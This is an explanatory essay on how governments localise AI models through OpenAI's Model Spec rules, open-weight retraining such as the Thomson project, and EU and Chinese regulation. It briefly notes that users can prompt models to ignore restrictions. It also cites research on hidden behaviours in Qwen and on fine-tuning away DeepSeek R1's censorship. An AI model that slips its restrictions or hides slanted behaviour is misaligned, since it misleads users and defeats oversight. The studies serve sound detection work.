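OpenAI starts from the same model everywhere because training a separate one for each country would cost too much, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor. Engineers instead do some extra post-training. To teach the model a dialect, for example, they make small adjustments that help it use the samples of that dialect already in its original training text.

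Suppose a ministry wants a history tutor that follows its syllabus. Roughly from the lightest change to the heaviest, the options are:

1. Standing instructions tell the model which terms to use and how to treat a pupil of a given age.
2. A search tool finds the relevant pages of the national curriculum and adds them to the pupil's question before the model answers.
3. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, adjusts the model itself. The data might be a few thousand sample answers written by the country's teachers.

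A ministry can rewrite standing instructions in an afternoon and publish them for parents to read. Fine-tuning can change behavior that instructions don't, but it is harder for outsiders to inspect. It also applies to only one set of model parameters, so the provider has to repeat it when moving the country to a new model. The provider can add an output filter whichever method it uses.

None of the three methods changes the first stage of training. If a model has absorbed a foreign government's phrases from its original training text, as Waight and colleagues found can happen, a few thousand sample answers from Tallinn may hide the effect on questions the teachers anticipated but not on others.

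### OpenAI's rules of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published its rules for localised versions. A model may use the local language, accent and tone, follow the local curriculum and teaching methods, and leave out content that local law prohibits.

OpenAI sets some limits, which it calls red-line principles, on every deployment, including the versions it makes for governments. It will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion, manipulation, or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it promises to safeguard privacy.

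OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. People must have easy access to safety-critical information. Localisation must not change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, the company must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI says it will identify any additions in the same way.

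A version that a government buys may fall outside these further promises. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged, but did not require, outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles. The Estonian school app runs on ChatGPT Edu, which is a subscription for organisations. OpenAI's promise that localisation won't slant the facts therefore covers an Estonian pupil using ordinary ChatGPT at home, but at school it may depend on what the ministry and OpenAI have agreed.

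OpenAI justifies giving developers this latitude by arguing that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That is plausible for shopping assistants, since an annoyed customer can go to another shop. A pupil whose school supplies one AI tutor can't switch so easily, and neither can someone applying for a permit at the only office that issues it. As another safeguard, users can always turn to OpenAI's consumer product, but this helps only people who suspect that something is missing.

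### Adding the national curriculum

Localisation is the easiest request to grant. In the February rules, OpenAI confirmed that it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated local curricula and teaching approaches. This was the only national pilot the company named, though it said it was exploring others. The Estonian programme has kept growing since.

Most of a curriculum doesn't conflict with OpenAI's limits. The company is unlikely to object if a tutor teaches fractions before percentages or assigns an Estonian novel. Difficulties begin when the curriculum takes a position that other countries dispute. South Korea's standards require the name "East Sea" for what Japan calls the Sea of Japan, and a localised tutor could presumably use that name, because OpenAI allows localisation to affect language. But if a pupil asks whether the Japanese name is wrong,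 and the ministry wants the tutor to say yes, the ministry is asking OpenAI to change the balance of facts. OpenAI would have to decide where language ends and substance begins, and its published rules don't define that boundary for place names.

The Model Spec also sorts moral questions into two kinds. On most of them, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and different cultural views without taking a stance. It should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. A civics curriculum might sort some questions differently. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds Estonia when it applies EU law, bans the death penalty, while the United States still carries out executions. A tutor that treated capital punishment as an open moral question would fit a reasonable reading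 of OpenAI's default, but an Estonian teacher could fairly object that it is a human rights question already settled in Europe.

The ministry can probably get the answer it wants, because developers are allowed to explicitly replace the default of objectivity. It first has to notice that the default answer differs from its curriculum, and the tests described earlier can help with that.

### Leaving out what is illegal

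A government can get more from a provider when its request is backed by law than when it only has a preference. The Model Spec of October 2025 says that in consumer products localisation should never override anything stronger than a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A ministry that only prefers that ChatGPT not discuss a subject has no claim under this rule, but it may have one if parliament makes the content illegal.

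Albergotti gives a hypothetical example of how this could work in the ordinary ChatGPT. If a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks the law there. Under OpenAI's February rules, a narrower omission would also need a notice. For example, if a country bans insults to its royal family and a user asks why a former minister went to prison, the model could describe the trial, leave out the remark about the king that led to it, and state that it has omitted a statement about the monarchy because of a legal restriction.

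Users learn from the notice which kind of information to look for elsewhere. A government may dislike this almost as much as the information itself, because censors often want the public not to notice that information is missing. OpenAI has ruled out hiding such omissions in its consumer product.

OpenAI's test is whether a law requires the omission, and its published rules set no conditions on how the law was made. A decree by an unelected ruler can meet that test, while a school curriculum that teachers, parents and historians agreed on after years of argument may not, if nobody made it a legal prohibition. The red lines are supposed to exclude the worst laws, but a ban on describing an opposition party's programme might count either as eroding participation in civic processes or as ordinary election law, since many democracies restrict political messages just before a vote. OpenAI would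 have to decide which applies in each country.

OpenAI can also fail to omit content that it has agreed to omit. Albergotti points out that language models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can prompt them to ignore their restrictions. A filter for banned words will miss paraphrases, and one strict enough to catch them will block some innocent questions. The legal exception therefore obliges the provider to try to omit the content, but does not give a government the certainty it gets from blocking a website.

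### Presenting the government's political line

The ordinary ChatGPT is not allowed to praise a contested policy at a government's request, because that would change the balance of facts. If a law required the praise, OpenAI would at least have to mark the added text.

OpenAI lets a developer building an assistant for an organisation replace the objective default. A foreign ministry could therefore have an assistant that drafts speeches from the government's position, as its diplomats already do. A public information service could use the same permission to present the government's view to citizens as a neutral summary. OpenAI's red line against manipulation might then apply, as might its usage policies, which forbid some kinds of intentional deception. OpenAI can act against the account of a developer who violates those policies.

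The United Arab Emirates may test this distinction. On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti reported that the company was working with the Emirati company G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him that they were designing a fine-tuned version for the country's government. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the new version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person involved in the work told him that the Emirati side wants the chatbot's political stance to match that of the ruling monarchy, which leaves open whether OpenAI agreed to that.

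In February the two sides were still working out the details. Albergotti expected the result to be fluent in the Emirati dialect and thought it might come with content restrictions. Residents would still have access to the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt that version to Emirati law and tell users when a restriction applied.

Even if the unnamed sources are right, the project could comply with OpenAI's rules, because the promise about the balance of facts covers consumer products and this version is for a government. Civil servants who draft a minister's letters know they are writing the minister's position. But if the government put the same model on a public website, a resident asking about a new law might think the answer was neutral.

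OpenAI also has a financial reason to satisfy this customer. MGX, a G42-backed investment vehicle, bought OpenAI shares in an October 2025 sale that valued the company at $500 billion, and Albergotti wrote that Emirati capital might matter again as OpenAI sought another $50 billion. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the brother of the UAE's president and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI therefore stands to gain from being generous when it interprets the limits, though none of this shows that it bent a rule. Few other host governments could offer it as much.

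### One revision for every country

OpenAI can also change the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft in May 2024, and OpenAI has revised the text repeatedly since. The revision of 29 October 2026 replaced the text worldwide, regardless of what any ministry had built on the old version. Mowshowitz compared the two versions, and Newsroom America summarised OpenAI's account of the changes. The table combines both accounts for the provisions that matter most to a host country.

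| Provision | Before | After 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line principles | Apply to every deployment, with extra promises for consumer products | Unchanged |
| Order of authority | OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's | Fundamentally unchanged |
| Objective point of view | Default that developers and users can explicitly replace | Kept, but the model should not infer a preferred viewpoint from what people seem to want to hear |
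| Emphasis of the root rules | Physical harm and the order of authority feature prominently | More emphasis on private information and "applicable laws" |
| Social norms | No separate default | New default to follow relevant norms |
| Side effects of the model's actions | Root rule, which nobody can override | Default that a user can override |
| Style | Detailed guidance | Mostly retired |

The main localisation rules appear to remain in place. In the 2025 text, the clause on localisation and its exception for legal compliance came under the heading of red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged. The promise of a notice in each answer is less secure. OpenAI made it in its February post, but the Model Spec of October 2025 committed the company only to "further transparency" when it adapts a model significantly, for example because of local laws. OpenAI could therefore drop the promise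 without changing the Spec.

Some of the changes may help host countries. A ministry can cite the new default on social norms when it asks for a tutor that follows local manners, and the heavier emphasis on applicable laws may strengthen a request based on a statute. But OpenAI still decides which norms are relevant and whose law applies. The rule against guessing what people want to hear also makes it harder for a government to get deference quietly. Under that rule, a model should not adopt the Emirati government's view merely because the user seems to be Emirati and likely to welcome it. Somebody has to explicitly tell the model to do so, and that instruction can leak or come out in an audit.

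Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do in a hard case. Host governments have good reason to agree, because their requests tend to be hard cases. They would learn more from sample answers on a disputed border, a curriculum that contradicts the objective default and a speech law that might cross a red line than from another easy example.

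Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the new text. Governments can reply like anyone else. OpenAI has also released the Model Spec into the public domain, so a ministry can copy it, rewrite the parts it disputes and bring the marked-up version to the next negotiation, though OpenAI has no obligation to accept the changes.

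Even a text that suited a ministry would not guarantee that a model's answers followed it. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog how often its models complied with the Model Spec in tests covering the whole document. GPT-4o scored 72 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The tests include matters such as tone and personality, so the scores don't measure how often answers about a country's history would break a rule. Still, a government can't assume that a model will follow an agreed change, even in a later release, since GPT-5.4 Thinking did no better than GPT-5 Thinking.

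### What other providers offer

Constantin notes that Microsoft also issued a rulebook for its AI in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, although little independent guidance exists for writing them. A ministry choosing between suppliers therefore has to compare texts that differ in form as well as content.

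The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution gives customers a position similar to the one they have with OpenAI. Customers, which Anthropic calls operators, can adjust many defaults of its model Claude, including its even-handedness on political questions, but they can't turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can seek help elsewhere.

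Claude should tell users when it won't discuss a subject. For a government that wants silence on that subject, this is in one respect stricter than OpenAI's promise of notices, because it would cover a Claude-based school tutor built by a ministry as well as Anthropic's own chatbot. But a pupil using the tutor may not learn the reason for the refusal, whereas someone using the ordinary ChatGPT should be told that a law is the cause.

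The Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, has offered adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, according to Google's documentation. Developers cannot turn off some protections, such as those for child safety. A ministry can use the filters to make a school app stricter than an app for adults. The filters don't change how Gemini describes a border or a war. The ministry would have to write standing instructions for that.

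The terms that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025 for its hosted service place the agreement under the law of mainland China. But in January of that year it also released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that lets anyone download and alter the model. If a ministry in another country has the engineers and computers, it can therefore change the downloaded model far more freely than OpenAI would let it change ChatGPT.

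### The argument over fixed limits

OpenAI's first argument for fixed limits is that governments can endanger their own citizens. At launch, it presented OpenAI for Countries as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines as including preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A government that could rewrite every political answer could use AI to persuade people in millions of private conversations. The limits also protect countries from one another. Japan, for example, could commission a consumer ChatGPT that left out South Korea's claim to Dokdo only if Japanese law required the omission, and users would then see a notice.

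A published limit also makes it easier for a provider to refuse a government, because it can point to a rule that applies to everyone instead of saying that one country's laws deserve less respect than a neighbour's. OpenAI also has some commercial reason to refuse. Albergotti thinks the immediate risk to a company that censors answers around the world is bad press. He also expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because people can run small open models on their own phones.

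The objection is that a foreign company then decides which national choices count. OpenAI's launch announcement, for example, described democratic AI and American leadership in AI as parts of one project. A democratic country can have reasons to doubt that the two always coincide. Its own elections and courts may also have settled a question that OpenAI treats as open, such as whether to allow the death penalty.

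Much of the objection concerns who interprets the limits. Democratic governments are more likely to disagree with OpenAI about what a balanced answer contains than to ask for the right to use a chatbot for persecution. The Model Spec of October 2025 instructs the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A view's acceptance varies by country, even though the evidence for it is the same everywhere. Nearly everyone in South Korea accepts the name East Sea, for example, while most of the world's English-language maps use Sea of Japan. If OpenAI counts acceptance worldwide, a small country's view will usually get little space. If it counts acceptance within each country, users will mostly get the views already common where they live. Both methods are defensible, and OpenAI decides which one to use for the consumer version of ChatGPT.

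## Adapting open models made abroad

A government can change an open-weight model without negotiating with the provider. An education ministry that has downloaded the weights and has suitable computers can run the model on its own premises, so pupils' questions never reach the developer. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, and its engineers can retrain the model.

A frozen model goes out of date, however. A version from 2026 has no information about the result of a 2027 election unless a search tool supplies it. The ministry also has to pay for the machines. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up nearly 800 gigabytes of memory, so running the model at that precision requires several of the most expensive AI chips. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.6-35B needs less than a tenth of that memory.

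### How the Thomson project retrained a Chinese model

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, the information company that owns the Reuters news agency, described how it had turned these two Qwen models into its own models for legal, tax and journalistic work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents the project, which was partly a collaboration with Imperial College London, as a blueprint for any institution that wants to build and govern its own AI.

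The team started from Alibaba's finished chat models instead of the base versions. This kept the skills that Alibaba's post-training had added, but also Alibaba's choices about contested subjects, so the team changed the values first. It took the new values from the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles that an open project drafts with public contributions and debate. Anyone may use and modify the text, so a country could replace the principles it disputes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had earlier gathered the public's preferences on an online deliberation platform, written them into a constitution and fine-tuned a language model to follow it.

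After an initial edit to the weights, the Thomson team fine-tuned the model on "chosen" answers. Experts asked an early model questions, including political and historical ones on which credible accounts differ or governments hold official positions. They corrected or rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. Each corrected answer became the "chosen" answer in a pair, and the model's original became the "rejected" one. Three open models rewrote further answers to produce more pairs, and another model removed rewrites that were outdated or evasive.

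The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In its basic form it minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of chosen answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to produce it than the old model, averaged over the answer's words. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the engineers choose. Before training, both gains are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 5 and training raises the chosen answer's gain to 0.1 and lowers the rejected answer's to −0.1. The bracket is then 0.2, so σ(5 × 0.2) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The engineers hope the model will also prefer the constitution's kind of answer on questions nobody wrote a pair for.

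The second stage was continued training on text, which mainly changes what a model knows. The team selected 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from a collection of more than 19 trillion. About a third came from curated proprietary documents and another third from machine-written versions of them. The rest was general text, mathematics and code, which the team included to keep the model from losing its other skills. A country could use its statutes, newspapers and literature in place of the proprietary documents.

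The model still lost general skills, so the team blended the new weights with the old ones:

merged weight = a × (weight after training) + (1 − a) × (weight before)

With a = 0.3, a weight that training moved from 1.0 to 2.0 would end up at 1.3. The team got better results from training hard and keeping a small share of the change than from training gently.

The last stage used more preference pairs and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours the ones that score best. Some of the scores were based on the constitution. Experts listed contested issues in more than 100 countries, and software turned them into rules and into questions designed to make the model break the rules. One issue was Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women. Under the rules, the model must not refuse to discuss the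 withdrawal just because it is sensitive, or write as if all Turks held one opinion. In one test question, a user whose professor says the withdrawal proves Turkey is "barbaric" asks for help arguing the point.

The table shows the computing cost of each stage of the larger model. The chip-hours come from figures by Chen and colleagues, who estimate that the final training run (excluding the value stage) cost less than $450,000, or at most about $5.12 per chip-hour. The dollar column applies that rate to every stage.

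| Stage | What it mainly changes | Chip-hours | Computing cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value stage | Answers on contested subjects | 210 | $1,100 |
| Continued training on text | Knowledge | 36,300 | $186,000 |
| Further preference training | Habits and form of answers | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Research skills, use of sources, adherence to the constitution | 50,500 | $259,000 |

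The chips were a small part of the cost. Chen and colleagues say the whole development cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments, and they expect to reuse most of that work. The team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists. Changing a model's values costs little once an institution has such a team and has decided which answers it wants.

### What the retraining achieved

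On a test of political neutrality, Qwen3.5-397B scored 51.5 out of 100. It scored 85.3 after the value stage, and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3, compared with 82.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, scored 31.3 and 91.0, so a buyer couldn't have guessed the scores from the developers' nationality.

In a separate test on disputed geopolitical subjects, the value stage alone raised the score by roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale, while the average over 18 tests of general ability changed by no more than a point. Five language models graded the geopolitical answers, so the result depends partly on which answers those models rate as balanced.

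Although the average stayed stable, some scores fell after the value stage. The model's score on adversarial tests, which are designed to provoke bad answers, fell from 95.9 to 78.8, and its score on a benchmark of long legal tasks fell from 70.6 to 56.3. The later stages raised these scores to 93.4 and 85.7. A ministry that could afford only the $1,100 value stage might therefore get a more neutral model that is also easier to misuse.

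Chen and colleagues call alignment with the constitution an aspiration and "make no claim of complete or guaranteed adherence". Their results also concern only one kind of value, engaging with a contested subject without taking sides. A country that wants a tutor to teach its curriculum's position would need different principles and different pairs, and the Thomson results don't show how well that would work.

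### National models with and without a foreign base

Governments were adapting foreign models well before Thomson. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how Singapore launched its roughly $52 million SEA-LION project in 2023 to serve 11 Southeast Asian languages. The team trained the first version from scratch. For the second, it took Llama 3, from the American company Meta, trained it further on Southeast Asian text and taught it to follow instructions in those languages. The third version, in November 2024, used Google's Gemma 2. Taiwan built Taide in a similar way, training Llama on government and business data in a $7.4 million project.

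The Netherlands chose to train its model, GPT-NL, from scratch on publicly available Dutch data, with a budget of about $15 million and a national supercomputer. It had not yet released the model when Chavez wrote. Training from scratch gives the Dutch developers control over the text that a model learns from first, which the Thomson team concedes it lacks, but it limits the model's size. The first SEA-LION models, also trained from scratch, had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Chavez reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 performed significantly better overall, although SEA-LION was better at judging the emotional tone of Southeast Asian text.

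Building a model at home doesn't guarantee local values either. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese, separate from Taide. Its answer to "What is National Day?" was 1 October, the date of China's National Day. Chavez thinks training data from China probably contributed to such mistakes.

### South Korea's dispute over foreign parts

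South Korea has had to decide how much foreign material a national model may contain. Its government is running a contest to produce one, and five consortia presented models in December 2025. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, benchmarks made up 40 per cent of the first-round score, expert review 35 per cent and user testing 25 per cent.

On 15 January 2026 the science ministry eliminated two teams, though observers had expected it to drop only one. The two were NC AI, which had come last, and Naver Cloud, part of the country's best-known internet company. Digital Today reported that Naver passed the benchmark test but failed on originality. The company acknowledged using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process.

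The ministry's technical requirements allow developers to use open-source tools, but they must train the model from scratch with their own architecture, data and learning process, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Its policy requirement is that the country control the model, without external licensing constraints. In Naver's defence, SemiAnalysis pointed out that the encoders were separate neural networks. A component that processes pictures probably has little influence on how a model describes the kingdoms that Korea and China both claim.

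After the decision, the ministry considered adding separate standards and points for building a model "from scratch" to the second round, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver declined to reapply, but in September a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a state-backed project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). In August the ministry dropped the start-up Motif Technologies despite its strong results on global benchmarks, leaving three teams in the main contest, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

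Most South Korean developers are not following the ministry's rule. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean developers published 1,845 models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 per cent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American models and 14.9 per cent on domestic ones. Qwen alone accounted for 46.8 per cent. The figures count published models, not users, but they show what developers choose when they decide by cost and ease of adaptation.

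The ministry's rule makes sense if the aim is to build national skill or avoid a foreign licence, but it is a poor test of a model's values. It would disqualify Thomson, whose makers nearly doubled their base model's neutrality score. A model trained from scratch could satisfy the rule and still have absorbed a foreign government's phrases from public text. Waight and colleagues found that this had happened with commercial models.

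### What survives retraining

Some of the behaviour that worries governments seems to come from post-training, which is the easier part of training to redo. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The two versions also matched on other subjects, but not on topics sensitive in China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such mismatch, which suggests that Alibaba's post-training had changed how Qwen2.5 handled those topics. The paper doesn't conclude that Alibaba did this deliberately.

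Retraining can undo part of an open model's censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused. Their versions refused fewer political questions and kept their ability to reason. The paper concludes that R1's censorship is more than a surface layer over a neutral model, but is not permanent.

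An adapted model can refuse fewer questions and still give slanted answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that altered models that no longer refuse questions about Taiwan still answer them differently depending on the script the user writes in. A ministry that counted refusals before and after retraining could therefore conclude that it had removed a slant that had only become less visible.

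A preference can also appear in one language and not another. Bladon and Bent tested a model from the French company Mistral on their stories about conflicts between two countries, using three languages. The model disfavoured France by odds of about 4 to 1 in English but favoured it by about 3 to 2 in French. The size of the change is uncertain because the model seldom gave either of the permitted answers in English. A team that fine-tuned a model on English examples and tested it only in English could still miss such a preference.

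The preferences a developer finds in a model also depend on the test cases. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 favoured China over Japan by odds of about 80 to 1, but over Indonesia by only about 2 to 1. An Indonesian developer who tested the model on disputes involving Indonesia would see little of the preference that a Japanese developer would find.

Gaps in knowledge are harder to fill by fine-tuning. If a base model was trained on little Estonian text, a few thousand sample answers won't teach it Estonian literature. Continued training can help if enough text exists. The Thomson team did not target new languages, and its model's multilingual score rose only from 77.6 to 78.4, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.7.

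Chen and colleagues acknowledge recent evidence that some properties from a model's first training may resist later change. They note that researchers have mostly tried to make safety features hard to remove, and they see little incentive for a developer to protect harmless properties in the same way. A government that wanted its political line to survive in versions adapted abroad would have an incentive, though none of these studies shows that a government has tried this.

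Foreign influence can also enter during retraining, because developers often use other companies' models to write or grade training examples. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* notes that Nvidia's documentation for one of its models lists post-training data generated with Chinese developers' models. Nvidia also says it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English. A host country that adapts an American model may therefore need to check it for Chinese influence as well.

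### What the country still depends on

A country that has downloaded a model keeps it even if the developer never releases another, but it must then improve the model itself or fall behind. Chen and colleagues argue that dependence on the developer fades over time, because a team can build each new version from its own last one and the original model matters less each time. This is plausible for values and specialist knowledge but less certain for general ability, since their own results began with a strong model that Alibaba had paid to train.

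Thomson's developers rate its base model, Qwen3.5-397B, as roughly equal to the best models of November 2025 and say that retraining made up as much as seven months of progress. Over 24 categories of tests, Thomson averaged 78.5, against 73.0 for its base and 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest scorer in the comparison. However, 13 of the categories covered law, tax or journalism, which the developers had trained it for. In coding, Thomson scored 39.9, below both its base at 43.9 and Opus at 57.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and in December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones.

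Licences can also limit what a country may do, and some are less permissive than DeepSeek's licence for R1. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the European Union to use its multimodal models (those that process images as well as text), though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Anyone running a programme that depends on one developer's models therefore has to check the terms of each new release.

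A country that adapts an open model still needs chips. The Thomson team used up to 368 of Nvidia's B200 processors at a time. South Korea plans a second programme, separate from the contest, to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open ones. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the programme should begin in March 2027, a month after the ministry expects to name two finalists in the existing contest. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion (83 per cent) would pay for 10,000 Nvidia processors. Even a model that met the ministry's strict definition of independence would therefore run on American hardware.

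### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Whoever retrains a model may also take on its developer's legal duties. The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, and guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes one. The test compares amounts of computing:

computing used for the modification > 1/3 × computing used to train the original model

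If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For most models this is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25.

Retraining the larger Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. A common estimate of the operations used in the original training is 6 × (parameters active for each token) × (number of training tokens). Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Assuming Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about 3.1 × 10^24, and a third of that about 1.0 × 10^24. Thomson Reuters would then be below the line. But if it could not estimate Alibaba's figure, the fixed line would apply, and the retraining would be about fourteen times that line.

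A modifier that crosses the threshold and puts its model on the EU market must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For a model without systemic risk, these duties cover only the modification, and some of the documentation duties do not apply if the modifier releases the result under a free and open licence.

The Thomson team's value-training stage took about 5.1 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/65 of the lower fixed threshold. Under the Commission's test, an institution that adds a large national archive to a model becomes its provider. One that only changes the model's answers on contested subjects usually does not, even if it reverses the model's position on every disputed border in Europe.

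## Setting objectives by law and by contract

The EU's AI Act can require an institution that retrains a model to document its work, but it lets the institution decide what the model should value. Other laws go further and regulate a platform's ranking formula or a chatbot's post-training. These laws bind a foreign provider whether or not it wants to negotiate.

### The European Union's rules on ranking

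The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms that serve people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. A platform without an office there must appoint a legal representative whom the authorities can hold liable. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Four duties concern recommender systems:

1. Platforms must publish the main criteria that determine what users see and explain why some count more than others. Small companies are exempt.
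2. The largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's behaviour or characteristics.
3. They must assess every year whether their recommenders contribute to systemic risks, such as harm to elections, children or mental health.
4. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.

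The first duty requires the video platform with the simplified formula to disclose that likely replies and long watches both matter, and why one matters more. The platform doesn't have to publish the weights, so an engineer could change them slightly without making the published description false.

A feed without profiling can't use predictions about the individual user, so users who choose it avoid the platform's usual objective. It might show the newest posts from accounts they follow. Users who keep the default still get the ranking the platform prefers. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed, and Meta said it would appeal.

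The duties on risk could also change the default. The European Commission objected to TikTok recommending more of whatever a user has already interacted with, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026). The Commission considers the endless repetition harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

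TikTok already tries to break up such sequences. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes its "dispersion models", which avoid a run of similar videos on themes that are permitted but may do harm in quantity. A simple way to get this effect would be to subtract a penalty for repetition:

adjusted score = score − d × (number of similar videos just shown)

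Suppose a video about loneliness scores 0.50, a cooking video scores 0.40, and the system subtracts d, set at 0.03, from the loneliness video's score for each similar video the user has already seen. After three similar videos, the loneliness video scores 0.41 and still ranks first. After four, it scores 0.38 and the user gets the cooking video. If d were 0.01, the switch would come only after eleven. Whoever sets d therefore decides how much sad content a sad teenager sees. Isola found that TikTok's risk report does not disclose how much repetition the company allows.

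Independent auditors check the largest platforms every year at the platforms' expense. The Commission can also demand data, inspect premises and require a company to explain its algorithms. The public has less information. TikTok rated all its "online engagement risks" together, as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. Isola points out that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether TikTok still repeatedly shows a user permitted videos on the same theme.

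A platform that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok, the maximum would be about $11 billion, based on the revenue of up to $186 billion that its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That article covers an earlier set of findings, from February 2026, on features such as infinite scroll. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. In July the Commission also objected to addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*).

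The November findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them. A final decision would probably require TikTok to show that it had reduced the harm, but let it choose the value of d. The EU is therefore closer to forbidding some effects of an objective than to setting the objective itself.

### China's rules on recommendation and generative AI

Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require companies that use recommendation algorithms in mainland China to uphold "mainstream" values and to display content that reflects them in prominent places, such as front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. A platform could comply by having editors pick the items or by adding a term to its ranking formula that raises the score of content the authorities favour. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they require companies to let users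 switch off personalised recommendations, much as the EU does.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Officials can then inspect them. The fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is tiny for a large company. But the authorities can also order a service to stop posting new information, which a video platform would struggle to survive for long.

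Separate rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must make sure that its output upholds "core socialist values". Pan and Xu described the security assessment that comes before release. A technical standard from 2024 put numbers on it:

- The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Of at least 1,000 drawn at random, 90 per cent must get acceptable answers.
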